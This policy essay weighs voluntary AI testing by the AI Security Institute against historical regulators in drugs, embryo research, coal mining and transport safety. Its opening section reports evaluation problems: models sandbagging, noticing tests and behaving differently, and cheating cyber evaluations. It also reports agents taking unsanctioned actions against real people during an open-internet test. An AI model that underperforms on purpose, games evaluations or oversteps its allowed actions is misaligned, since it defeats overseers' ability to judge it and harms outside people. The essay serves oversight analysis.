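A model can spoil an evaluation by performing below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In the *Trends Report*, AISI confirmed that models could sandbag subtly when instructed to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that had sandbagged without being told to. It found none that reasoned openly about underperforming, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being evaluated and behaved differently. AISI noted that the monitor might have missed sandbagging that a model did not write about.

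Better detectors may not solve the problem. AISI's probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model using tools for a complex task. Testers also have trouble telling deliberate failure from an honest mistake, and models make more mistakes on hard tasks, where testers most need to know the difference.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) put an agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform and took some precautions to disguise the environment's location. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is and sandbagging makes it look less capable,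 so testers who overlook either will misjudge the model.

In an undated *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI argues that testers are losing the ability to observe models that believe nobody is watching. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not," the researcher writes. This is a serious objection to tests of how a model will choose to behave. It applies less to tests of ability, because a model that completes a difficult attack in a test has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to do the task or decided not to.

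Testers can make their tests more realistic, but this can endanger people outside the test. On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation in which agents had open access to the internet and some safety filters were off. It had run the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it and later changed its security. The test revealed behaviour that a more artificial one might have missed, but it exposed people who had never agreed to take part to the agents' actions.

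The incident also helps explain why a clean result does not prove a model is safe. For the *Trends Report*, AISI normally ran each task 10 times. If agents misbehave in 10 of every 122 runs, or about 8%, and each run is independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 10 runs is 0.918¹⁰, or about 43%. For behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs, the chance of missing it is about 90%. A popular model may carry out millions of tasks a day, so its users would meet such behaviour constantly. More runs would help, but they cannot reveal dangers that no one thought to test for.

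### An illustration: access, detection and action

A calculation shows how these limits combine with legal authority. Let *v* be the chance that a dangerous model reaches the tester, *s* the chance that the test finds the danger, and *a* the chance that someone then prevents the harm. The share of dangers prevented is *v* × *s* × *a*. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | *v* | *s* | *a* | Share prevented |
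|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Legal powers, same quality of testing | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Legal powers, weak testing | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Voluntary testing, riskiest models withheld | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Legal powers, less cooperation | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Legal powers, half of dangerous models out of reach | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

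Out of 100 dangerous models, 80 reach the voluntary tester, who finds the danger in 48, and someone prevents the harm from 24. With legal powers and equally good testing, harm from 54 would be prevented. Most of the gain comes from the power to act. Raising *v* to 1.0 while leaving *a* at 0.5 would prevent harm from only 30 models, whereas raising *a* to 0.9 while leaving access voluntary would prevent harm from about 43. A law that gave AISI access to every model without giving anyone the power to act on its findings would therefore bring the smaller improvement.

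A regulator with legal powers prevents less harm than voluntary testing if its testers are poor enough, because it cannot act on a danger that nobody has found. With these numbers, it needs to detect about 27% of dangers to match the voluntary system. Even if compulsion led engineers to stop volunteering information, as some fear, and the share of dangers detected, *s*, fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the regulator would still prevent 36 harms out of 100. The law would make matters worse only if *s* fell below about 0.27, which might happen if a test depended heavily on internal documents that the law did not cover.

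The value of *v* is easy to overestimate. Suppose developers release 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and show the tester 95. If the five missing models are all dangerous, *v* is only 0.5 even though the tester has seen 95% of the models, and voluntary testing prevents 15% of the harm instead of 24%. Narayan's statement that AISI had access to almost every Western frontier model would be reassuring only if the exceptions were no more dangerous than the rest. Legal powers can also achieve less if a foreign government keeps models out of the regulator's reach, as in the last row of the table, where they achieve only slightly more than ordinary voluntary testing.

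Using a single value of *a* for every kind of danger is also misleading. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day, so the voluntary value may already be close to 0.9 for inexpensive repairs. Voluntary testing would then prevent about 43 harms in 100, not far below the 54 prevented with legal powers. If the only remedy is to cancel a profitable launch, a company might act on a warning one time in 10, and voluntary testing would prevent only about five. Legal authority matters most when acting on a finding would cost the company a lot of money, and these are the cases with the least public evidence. A regulator might not reach 0.9 either, because a court could suspend its order or the model might already be available for download.

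The formula also leaves out false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of the 90 harmless models in the last example, a regulator that acted on 90% of the test's findings would hold back about four of them and stop five of the 10 dangerous ones. Under a voluntary system, a developer that knew the alarm was false could release the model anyway.

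## British drug safety and embryo research: voluntary bodies replaced by statutory ones

Britain has twice let a body without legal powers judge whether risky new work should go ahead, and both times Parliament later made the arrangement compulsory. The Committee on Safety of Drugs began to examine new medicines in 1964, and the government started to license them by law in 1971. For embryo research and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Parliament passed an Act in 1990 that replaced a voluntary authority founded in 1985 with a statutory one. Unlike AISI, both voluntary bodies told applicants whether to proceed, so they resembled regulators in most respects but could not enforce their decisions.

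### The decision to start without a law

In 1962 the British public learned that thalidomide, a sedative that many women had taken during pregnancy, had caused severe birth defects. Companies then faced few obstacles to selling a new drug. A government sub-committee chaired by Lord Cohen of Birkenhead proposed that independent experts review a drug's toxicity tests before any clinical trial and its trial results before general sale. The experts would then collect reports of side effects. Lord Newton, a health minister, accepted the plan on 4 April 1963. He told Parliament that the industry and the medical profession had promised to cooperate (Hansard, 1963).

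Two members of the sub-committee, the MP Sir Hugh Linstead and a Mr Grosset, dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. Baroness Summerskill took up their case in the Lords six days later, describing their note as the view of the Pharmaceutical Society, the pharmacists' professional body (Hansard, 1963).

The majority wanted a law too. In a passage of their report that an MP read out in May, they said legislation was "urgently required" and that interim measures must not become "a justification for delaying this essential task" (Hansard, 1963). They proposed a voluntary scheme because a comprehensive law would take time to write and drug testing had to improve at once. The MP had a bill ready and argued that it was "immediately possible". Three days later Kenneth Robinson, Labour's health spokesman, asked why the Ministry of Health was "dragging its feet" and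 said it had held a working party's report for nearly a year (Hansard, 1963).

### How the Dunlop committee worked

Enoch Powell, the Conservative health minister, chose Sir Derrick Dunlop, a Scottish physician and pharmacologist, to chair the committee. The manufacturers' trade associations promised that their members would submit new drugs to it and not test or sell them against its advice. The committee had no power to enforce this promise. Its members were unpaid practising physicians, according to The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*, and a small paid staff of doctors and pharmacists supported them.

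A company with a new drug sent the committee details of the drug's chemistry and pharmacology and the results of toxicity tests. The committee decided whether doctors could try the drug on patients and, after those trials, whether the company could sell it. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), a column by a former assistant editor of the British Medical Journal, put the average time for this second decision at under three months. If the staff saw a weakness in a submission, they telephoned the company's medical director without waiting for the next meeting. Most of the staff doctors had worked in the industry.

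*A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018) is more critical of this closeness. Committee members could not be employees of drug companies, but they could own shares in them or accept their research grants. The committee reviewed drugs in confidence, so doctors and patients could not check its reasoning. At the end of 1965 it had just six doctors, three pharmacists and some administrators.

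The workload was large for so few people. Hansard (1972) gives 791 submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969 and 714 in 1970. In 1969 about 91% were new formulations or mixtures of established drugs rather than new substances, according to Hansard's *Drugs Committee on Safety*. The committee approved 633 of these and rejected 31, and companies withdrew 29. Another 75 stalled, more than twice the number rejected, generally because the company still had not supplied adequate evidence after the committee asked for more.

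### Drugs sold without clearance

In February 1965 an MP asked Robinson, by then minister of health, about ten drugs the committee had recently rejected. Robinson replied that the committee had no evidence that any of them was on sale (Hansard, 1965). He said its decisions were confidential unless a company sold a drug without or against the committee's advice. He believed the possibility of a public statement in such a case was "a very powerful sanction".

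Robinson had a chance to use this sanction five months later, in July, when he told the Commons that five drugs, all from different manufacturers, appeared to have gone on sale without clearance. He attributed all five cases to misunderstandings and thought it would be "invidious" to name the drugs or the companies (Hansard, 1965). The committee had since cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were no longer on sale.

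*Living with Drugs* therefore slightly overstated compliance when it said that manufacturers had submitted their products and accepted the committee's decisions ever since the scheme began. But the scheme recovered from the lapses. Robinson named no companies, so outsiders could not tell whether the lapses were misunderstandings, as he said, or whether a company or two had taken a chance and backed down when the committee noticed.

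The record from 1968 to early 1972 looks better still. The committee and its statutory successor recommended restrictions on sale, new warnings and narrower medical uses for various products, and the companies accepted every recommendation. Neither body recommended a complete withdrawal, although companies withdrew some products after informal talks with the staff. This is good evidence that companies cooperated with modest requests. It is weaker evidence of what a company would have done if the committee had publicly demanded that it withdraw a profitable drug, because the committee never made such a demand in those years.

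### Yellow Cards and an old drug

The committee also asked doctors to report suspected side effects on postage-paid yellow cards, which gave the Yellow Card scheme its name. It asked for reports of any suspected reaction to a new drug and any serious reaction to an old one. Doctors were sending about 1,000 cards a month in 1964. William Inman, a former medical adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries, oversaw the scheme using a slide rule and a hand-cranked adding machine. He lacked reliable figures for how common a symptom normally was, so he compared the reactions reported for chemically similar drugs.

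The first drug that came to Inman's attention, one for widening blood vessels, caused jaundice. The manufacturer agreed to withdraw it, and nobody sought publicity. He preferred to settle problems this way. Owen Wade, deputy chairman of the subcommittee on adverse reactions, later argued that publicity would have shown doctors the value of reporting. Doctors reported perhaps 10% of the serious reactions they saw, and a smaller share of birth defects.

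The committee was created because of birth defects, but Inman later wrote that it had been obvious from the start that the scheme could not detect them. A defect appears months after the mother takes the drug, and a paediatrician who sees the child may know nothing about her prescriptions. Companies had to test new drugs on pregnant animals, but the requirement did not apply to drugs already on sale.

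Primodos, a hormone pill that doctors used as a pregnancy test, had been on sale since 1950. In 1967 Isabel Gal, a paediatrician, suggested in *Nature* that such pills might cause spina bifida. Inman privately agreed with her that the pills were "not essential", since risk-free urine tests were available. Norway and several other countries were more cautious, but Primodos stayed on the British market until its manufacturer withdrew it in 1978. An official expert group concluded in 2017 that the evidence did not support a causal link with birth defects. Olszynko-Gryn and colleagues leave that question open but argue that the regulators failed either way, because the drug had no benefit to justify even a small risk.

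Legal powers did not solve this problem. For the last seven of those eleven years, ministers could revoke a licence under a statutory licensing system. The Medicines Act gave existing products their licences automatically, and the government did not set up a committee to review them until 1975. The review ended in 1990.

### The Medicines Act 1968

When Robinson introduced the Medicines Bill in February 1968, he told the Commons that the voluntary system had the full support of the industry and the professions (Hansard, *Medicines Bill*). But the committee had already asked for a law. Its annual report for 1965 said that its lack of powers had not hampered it because manufacturers cooperated, and that the arrangements should have "permanence within the framework of legislation". It made sense to ask while relations were good, because a voluntary scheme can collapse when a company decides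 to break its promise.

The Bill also covered much that the committee never had, including factories, wholesalers, pharmacies, labels and advertisements. Existing law, which mostly dated from between the wars, let anyone sell medicines anywhere, except for a limited list of substances.

Under the new law, a doctor needed a certificate before testing a new drug on patients, and the company needed a product licence before selling it. Ministers issued the licences but had to consult an expert committee before refusing one on grounds of safety, quality or effectiveness. The committee had to hear the company before advising refusal. The company then had 28 days to take its case to the Medicines Commission, an advisory body above the expert committees. After a final refusal, it could ask the High Court to quash the decision as unlawful, though the court could not grant the licence itself. The Act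 also set penalties for companies that ignored a refusal.

Robinson said the Bill would have been "a less good Bill" without the committee's four years of experience, and he planned to keep its working methods. The staff who served the expert committees would also handle licence applications, so that companies could still settle most questions by talking to people who knew the experts' views. Dunlop became chairman of the Medicines Commission. Eric Scowen, who already chaired the voluntary committee, headed the statutory Committee on Safety of Medicines from January 1971, according to Hansard (1997). Inman also stayed on.

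Maurice Macmillan, replying for the Conservatives, was not reassured by Robinson's good intentions. He pointed out that the courts would interpret the words of the Act, regardless of how the minister meant to use them. He objected especially to a power to enter shops and factories without suspicion of an offence. But he thought the Bill's purpose admirable and said he would vote for it.

Licensing began on 1 September 1971. Hansard (1978) records the outcomes to the end of 1977, which allow a rough comparison with the voluntary system.

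| Outcome | Voluntary: reformulations and mixtures, 1969 | Statutory: new applications, September 1971 to 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 633 (82%) | 2,342 (59%) |
| Refused | 31 (4%) | 103 (3%) |
| Withdrawn by the company | 29 (4%) | 850 (21%) |
| Stalled or still under consideration | 75 (10%) | 705 (18%) |
| Total | 768 | 4,000 |

Outright refusals were rare under both systems. Withdrawals were much more common under the statutory one, and some followed safety problems while others were purely commercial. The 1969 figures leave out drugs with new active substances, which were probably the hardest to approve, so the comparison cannot show that the Act made the experts stricter. It does suggest that legal powers did not lead them to reject applications in large numbers. When the authorities refused an application, almost always on safety grounds, the company could not legally sell that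 product.

The Spectator's columnist saw no need to replace the old committee. He thought it had worked without "a single important boob", at a fraction of the cost of the American Food and Drug Administration, and that Robinson was replacing it because he had opposed the voluntary scheme in 1963 and felt bound by what he had said. The economists Hartley and Maynard (1982) found that the rules were delaying clinical trials and discussed a return to a voluntary scheme. Soon after their 1980 survey, however, the government substantially reduced the delays by exempting suitable trials from the certificate, while keeping the statutory system.

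### Whether the committee delayed the law

Newton had promised in 1963 that the government would keep preparing legislation while the committee did its work. In April 1966 an MP asked when the committee would get stronger powers. Robinson, who had attacked the previous government for its slowness, replied that he would legislate "when Parliamentary time permits" and that a voluntary scheme was operating in the meantime with full cooperation (Hansard, 1966). His answer is direct evidence that the scheme, with companies and doctors cooperating, made waiting easier to defend, as Cohen's sub-committee had feared.

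The drug safety case is weaker evidence that the voluntary scheme delayed statutory regulation. Robinson said in 1968 that the legislation had been "gestating for a good 10 years", so the ministry had been slow even before the committee existed. The Act was also long and complex, and a new government had taken office in 1964. The eight years from the sub-committee's report to the first licences was short compared with the wait in American coal mining, where federal inspectors went decades without strong powers.

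The committee was clearly better than doing nothing until the Act was ready, which would have let companies sell new drugs without any outside review for another seven years and eight months. It is less certain that the committee was better than the bill an MP was offering in May 1963, because a short law might have made screening compulsory from about the same date. Such a law would have been written without the benefit of the committee's experience, but Parliament could have amended it later. Apart from the committee's own request for permanence, I find no sign that its work brought the Act forward, though it probably made the Act better.

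Historians also differ over the committee's relationship with the industry. *Orphans in the Market* describes a government that cooperated with domestic manufacturers before and after the Act. In American debates about slow drug approval, participants praised Britain's flexible approach to evidence of effectiveness and its greater attention to drugs after sale. Olszynko-Gryn and colleagues emphasise how closely officials consulted companies and how much the government valued drug exports during the economic troubles of the 1970s. Both accounts cover years in which the regulator had full legal powers. The Act let officials refuse a company but did not guarantee that they would be willing to.

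### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

The first birth after IVF, in July 1978, caused excitement and alarm, and in 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under Baroness Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license infertility services and embryo research. Politicians disagreed about whether to allow the research at all. In February 1985 the Commons voted by a large majority at second reading for a bill to ban embryo research, introduced by the former health minister Enoch Powell, but the bill ran out of time.

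A month after that vote, the Medical Research Council, a public research funder, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, a professional body, founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority. AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue, describes the Authority as an interim measure until the government legislated. It licensed centres that offered infertility treatment and researchers who worked with eggs, sperm and embryos. Applicants described their work and any specific research proposals, and members of the Authority normally visited the centre before deciding whether to grant a licence.

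These visits went further than the drugs committee's reviews, which relied on what companies sent in. But the Authority had less political support. Ministers had appointed Dunlop's committee and announced the industry's promises themselves, whereas in April 1986 a health minister said only that his department had "noted with interest" the Authority's first annual report (Hansard, 1986). It was also legal for a clinic to work without a licence from the Authority.

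The government consulted, then published a White Paper in 1987 with a framework for legislation. The Authority meanwhile renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, showing that it expected to be replaced. In October 1989 the Labour MP Harriet Harman asked whether the government would put the Authority on a statutory basis. David Mellor, a health minister, replied that the government would bring forward legislation "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard, 1989). Unlike Robinson, who had used the drugs committee's work as a reason to wait in 1966, Mellor did not use the Authority's work to justify delay.

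Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, five years after the Authority began. The argument over whether to permit embryo research explains the delay at least as well as the Authority's existence does. Voluntary licensing may even have helped the law's supporters, who could point to working inspections when opponents called for a ban. It also let researchers continue in the meantime, which some of those opponents would have counted against it.

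### What the 1990 Act added

The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license all British fertility clinics and embryo research. When the Authority launched its first annual report in 1992, its chairman, Colin Campbell, said that it had refused licences at four centres, two for treatment and two for research, because they fell too far short of its standards. The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992) also reported that the Authority had closed a clinic for using fresh sperm from donors who had not had an HIV test. A voluntary authority could have criticised such a clinic and refused it a licence, but could not have stopped it from treating patients.

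Again, only a small share of applicants were refused, out of 157 centres. Most centres could evidently meet the standards, and the new power mattered for the few that could not or would not.

Parliament also settled a moral question for everyone, which a funding council and a medical college could not do. The Act permits research on embryos for up to 14 days and requires a licence for each project. The licensing requirement also covers techniques developed since 1990. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing debate* recounts that in 2015 Kathy Niakan, a researcher at the Francis Crick Institute in London, had to apply to the same authority before she could edit the genes of human embryos. Ireland had no comparable authority, and *Determining the status of non-transferred embryos in Ireland* calls its regulation of fertility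 treatment fragmented.

### Why companies and clinics complied

Drug companies had strong reasons to keep their promise. Their sales of prescription medicines depended on doctors, and the medical profession had backed the committee. A company known to have ignored Dunlop would have had trouble persuading doctors that its product was safe, especially so soon after thalidomide. Trade associations could negotiate for the manufacturers, and the industry was small enough for the committee's staff to deal with companies' medical directors by telephone.

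The government also paid for most prescriptions. Powell (1966), in *A new look at Medicine and Politics*, called the state's commitment to supply drugs through the National Health Service "literally 'open-ended'". He did not connect this with the safety committee, but a company that depended on the government as a customer had little to gain from a public quarrel with the health minister. The government also depended on the industry. In the early 1950s officials worried about the cost of new drugs but avoided price rules that might upset a successful export industry, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*. A government in that position could expect companies to cooperate with most requests, but would hesitate to make a very costly one.

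In embryo research, professional ties probably did more to secure compliance. Many of the people who needed licences were gynaecologists or scientists, and the gynaecologists' own college and a major research funder had founded the Authority. Anyone who defied it risked losing the respect of colleagues and perhaps a future grant. A private clinic that did no research and had plenty of paying patients had less to lose.

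Both groups also expected a law. The Spectator's columnist thought drug companies could plainly see that defying the committee would force the government to legislate. Embryo researchers faced a possible ban, so they had even more reason to show that licensing could work. The drug companies cooperated throughout nearly eight years of voluntary control, which suggests that a law did not have to be imminent to influence them. But ministers of both parties had publicly said that one was coming, and a bill was before Parliament halfway through that period.

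## American coal mines and transport accidents: investigation with and without enforcement

British drug companies spent less than eight years under the voluntary Dunlop committee before licensing began. American coal mines took far longer to come under legally enforced safety rules. Congress created the US Bureau of Mines in 1910 to find out why so many miners were dying, but the Bureau's engineers could not enter a coal mine without the owner's permission until 1941, and owners did not face fines for every breach of a safety standard until 1969. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, still cannot make rules or ground an aircraft, but it can do without those powers because other agencies have them.

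### The disasters of 1907 and the Act of 1910

In December 1907 a series of explosions killed more than 600 American coal miners. The worst was at Monongah in West Virginia. *A Century of Bureau of Mines/NIOSH Explosives Research*, by Mainiero and Verakis, gives its reported toll as 362 but cites a later book that puts it close to 500. Mining was also dangerous in ordinary years. John Breslin's official history for the CDC, the American public health agency, puts the 1910 death rate at 3.91 per 1,000 coal miners, compared with 1.70 in England and 1.98 in Prussia. Existing methods could therefore probably have prevented many of the American deaths.

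Mine safety was then a matter for the states. Illinois passed the first law on soft-coal mines in 1872 and 24 other states followed over the next 45 years, but mine owners often broke these laws. European research had also not convinced many in the industry that coal dust could explode without methane, the gas that seeps out of coal seams.

In the founding Act, the U.S. Congress (1910) told the Bureau of Mines to investigate mining methods, "especially in relation to the safety of miners", and to publish reports with recommendations. Section 5 denied its staff "any right or authority in connection with the inspection or supervision of mines" in any state. Like South Korea's AI institute, the Bureau had a statutory mandate but no power over the companies it studied. In 1914 the Bureau wrote that the national government was to investigate and publish, the states were to legislate and inspect,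 and owners were to make improvements as these proved practical.

### Research that owners could ignore

The Bureau was good at settling technical questions. In October 1911 it set off a coal dust explosion in air containing no methane at its experimental mine in Bruceton, near Pittsburgh. More than 1,200 people toured the mine and watched a demonstration. After that, it was much harder for mine owners to claim that coal dust was harmless.

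The Bureau also tested explosives. Miners commonly broke up coal with black powder, which burns with a long, hot flame. According to Mainiero and Verakis, 111 major explosion disasters killed 3,316 people between 1901 and 1910, and blasting set off about 44% of the disasters. The Bureau published a list of "permissible" explosives with shorter, cooler flames, and in 1912 alone it ran more than 10,000 tests and added 32 products to the list. It also trained miners in first aid and rescue, and several states tightened their laws on electrical equipment after it made recommendations.

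But the safer methods spread slowly. Permissible explosives made up about 10% of the explosives used in coal mines in 1910 and did not pass half until 1940. Rock dusting took even longer. In rock dusting, a mine owner spreads powdered rock over the coal dust so that a flame has too little fuel to travel through the tunnels. By 1922 the Bureau had confirmed that this helped prevent dust explosions. In 1940 only 9.1% of underground soft-coal mines used rock dusting, although these were mostly large mines and produced 55.7% of the coal.

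Roof bolts, long steel rods that clamp together the layers of rock above a tunnel, spread much faster than rock dust. They were meant to prevent falls of rock and coal, which killed more miners than explosions did, even in 1907. The Bureau helped a company try the bolts in an Illinois mine in 1947, and by 1957 it estimated that mines with roof bolts were producing more than half of all underground soft coal. Bolts also made machinery easier to move, because they replaced the wooden posts that had held up the roof, while rock dust cost money and produced no extra coal. Owners took the Bureau's advice quickly when it also helped their business, much as OpenAI took a day to fix flaws that endangered its own customers.

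Before 1941 the Bureau of Mines inspected mines only with permission and kept the results confidential. In 1932 its safety staff wrote 204 inspection reports on mines and other sites. They gave 84 to the operators and published none, so a miner could not learn from the Bureau whether his mine was dangerous.

The Bureau's technical capacity was not secure either. During the Depression it lost about a third of its staff in nine months of 1933, and it had to stop its research on roof falls, the industry's leading cause of death.

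### Powers added after disasters

Congress usually gave the Bureau more power soon after a disaster.

| Disaster | Act | What the Bureau gained | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 600 deaths in several explosions, December 1907 | 1910 | A duty to investigate and publish | Any right to inspect |
| Several explosions in 1940, including one with 91 deaths at Bartley, West Virginia | 1941 | Entry to coal mines | Federal safety standards |
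| 111 deaths at Centralia, Illinois, March 1947 | 1947 | Federal standards for one year | Any means of enforcing them |
| 119 deaths at West Frankfort, Illinois, December 1951 | 1952 | Power to order miners out of imminent danger | Fines for breaking the standards |
| 78 deaths at Farmington, West Virginia, November 1968 | 1969 | Fines for every violation, and at least four inspections a year of each underground mine | Independence from a department that also promoted mining |

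The 1941 Act produced the best measure of what inspectors could achieve by advice alone. It let them enter any coal mine and tell the owner what to fix. According to the CDC history, owners voluntarily followed about 200,000 recommendations, or 35%, in the first four and a half years, which implies that they did not follow about 370,000. Owners may have dealt with the worst hazards first, so the 35% they followed could have removed more than 35% of the danger, but most of the problems that inspectors identified in individual mines remained.

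The 1947 standards did little to change this. An inspector who found a violation could notify the owner and the state's mining agency but could do nothing more. The standards lapsed after a year.

Ineffective rock dusting probably contributed to the West Frankfort explosion of December 21, 1951, nearly 30 years after the Bureau had confirmed that the method worked. The 1952 Act required enough rock dust to keep at least 65% of the material on mine surfaces incombustible. Congress could write such a precise rule largely because the Bureau had spent decades studying dust explosions.

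Inspectors could also order miners out of a mine in imminent danger, and an owner who ignored the order or refused to let an inspector in faced a civil penalty. But the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, by today's Mine Safety and Health Administration, notes that the Act set no fine for breaking the safety standards themselves. An owner could save money by neglecting a standard until an inspector arrived, and then comply at no extra cost. The Act also exempted surface mines and any mine with fewer than 15 employees.

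Even these limited powers had quick results. In the first year, more than 1,500 mines used rock dust for the first time and more than 1,200 gave up black powder. The Act was not the only cause, because rock dusting had already spread during the 1940s, when some states made it compulsory, and the West Frankfort disaster must have frightened some owners into action. But the mines that gave up black powder had kept using it until then, although the Bureau had warned about it since its foundation.

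In 1966 Congress extended the law to small underground mines and let inspectors order miners out after repeated, unjustified violations. The explosion at Farmington two years later led to the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, which added fines for all violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones. It also limited miners' exposure to coal dust, which causes black lung disease. Government doctors had suggested about the same limit as safe after studying Pennsylvania miners between 1928 and 1931, but it took almost 40 years to become law.

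### Deaths before and after enforcement

Coal mining became much safer over these decades, but the federal death counts do not give enforcement all the credit.

| Year | Deaths in coal mines | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 3,242 | 4.8 |
| 1910 | 2,821 | 3.9 |
| 1940 | 1,388 | 2.6 |
| 1952 | 548 | 1.4 |
| 1967 | 222 | 1.6 |
| 1977 | 139 | 0.6 |

The death rate fell by a third between 1910 and 1940, when the Bureau could only do research, train people and give advice. By 1952 it had fallen by almost another half, still before inspectors had any real power to enforce safety. This is evidence that investigation can save lives without enforcement. The Bureau's explosives, lamps and training probably saved many, but state laws were also becoming stricter and the union was pressing for safer mines.

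Much of the fall in deaths came from a fall in the number of miners, as machines replaced manual labor. Deaths per million tons of coal also fell by almost half between the two world wars, from 3.91 to 2.04, but this measure overstates the improvement in safety. If a machine lets each miner dig twice as much coal, deaths per ton halve even if the work is no safer. Deaths per 1,000 miners are a better guide, though they don't account for how many days each miner worked.

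By that measure there was no progress between 1952 and 1967, even with the limited powers of the 1952 Act. The Act was aimed at explosions and other disasters, but most miners died in smaller accidents. The rate then fell by more than half in the decade when fines and frequent inspections began. *Coal mine safety achievements in the USA*, a paper on federal safety research, includes the 1969 Act among the major factors in the long-term trend. The timing supports this, although more coal was also coming from surface mines, which are safer than underground ones. The count of workers also began to include office staff in the 1970s, which slightly lowers the later rates.

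### Why enforcement left the Interior Department

From 1913 the Bureau's legal mission was both to improve miners' health and safety and to increase "efficiency" and "economic development" in the mineral industries. These goals conflicted little while the Bureau only did research, because a safer explosive, for example, could serve both. Once its inspectors could close a mine, they could reduce the output that other officials were trying to raise.

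The Bureau separated the administration of inspection from research in 1954–55. In 1973 the interior secretary moved enforcement into a new agency within the Interior Department, according to MSHA to avoid "any appearance of a conflict of interest" between enforcing safety standards and developing mineral resources. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 then transferred enforcement to the Labor Department, whose main concern is workers, and created the present agency. It also set up an independent commission where mine owners could appeal most of the agency's enforcement actions.

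The official reason was about appearances, and it is harder to show that promoting the industry weakened enforcement. The Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* says that the Bureau came to focus more on production than on workplace safety, and it blames the coal lobby for limiting the effect of federal laws. But Congress had not given the Bureau the powers to inspect and fine, so the Bureau's own priorities cannot be the main reason it was weak before 1952.

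The mining case is stronger evidence against combining promotion with enforcement than against combining research with enforcement. Researchers supplied the tests and measurements that inspectors later enforced, and they needed to know what was going wrong in working mines. The research stayed with the Bureau until the Bureau closed in 1996, then continued at the CDC. CAISI has a mix of duties similar to the early Bureau's, since it tests models and also defends American technology against foreign regulation. AISI sits in a department that also wants the AI industry to grow. The conflict would become more serious if a legislature gave either body the power to block a release without moving it out of its current department.

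### How an accident becomes a recommendation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967. It has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. The Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant railway, road, marine and pipeline accidents. Its staff recover flight recorders, examine wreckage in its own laboratories and question witnesses.

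Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Board can subpoena evidence from witnesses and companies and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who then disobeys the court can be punished for contempt. AISI lacks this power to obtain documents. The Board does not have the other powers of a regulator, and a note in the U.S. Code confirms that it has no authority to issue certificates or permits. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the Board tells the organisations it writes to, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

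At the end of an investigation, the Board determines the probable cause and publishes a report. It sends recommendations to whoever is best placed to act, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or an airline. It can also make recommendations before the investigation ends. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. About five weeks later the Board warned that one helicopter route passed too close to aircraft using a particular runway, and the transportation secretary acted immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

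The Board recorded 356 changes in 2025 that were made without a formal recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle ran into the end of a track in Pennsylvania, the transit authority worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for approaching the last station from 15 to 5 miles an hour. These changes resemble the repairs that AI developers have made after government tests.

### The regulator's duty to answer

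The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is part of the Department of Transportation. Under the U.S. Code, the transportation secretary must give a formal written reply to a recommendation from the Board within 90 days, saying whether the department intends to adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department plans to adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The Board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The secretary must also report to Congress every year on refused and unfinished recommendations about airlines, and explain any missed deadlines.

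The secretary can still refuse, but must say so. No British law requires a similar response to AISI's findings. Such a duty would not force a developer or minister to act, but it would create a record of who had rejected a warning and why. Some findings about weapons or cyber-attacks would be too sensitive to publish, so replies to them might have to go to a parliamentary committee in private.

The Board decides whether each reply is acceptable and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient finishes the work or the Board gives up on persuading it. This usually takes several years. The Board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967 and closed over 13,000, and it says recipients implemented 82% of those it closed.

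That figure leaves out the open recommendations, including some that recipients have resisted for years. If recipients never carried out any of them, the share would be roughly two-thirds. The figure also counts a clearer maintenance manual the same as a costly aircraft redesign. The FAA's results for 2025 were worse than the long-run average. The Board closed nine recommendations to the agency as acceptable and six as unacceptable, and another 60 were still open with replies that the Board considered unacceptable.

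Even two-thirds is well above the 35% that mine inspectors achieved in the 1940s. The comparison is loose, because the inspectors made hundreds of thousands of small demands of individual owners, while the Board makes relatively few and publicises them. The Board also has the advantage that a manufacturer receiving a recommendation knows the FAA could later make the change compulsory, whereas before 1952 a mine owner had no such reason to listen to a federal inspector.

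### Fuel tanks after TWA Flight 800

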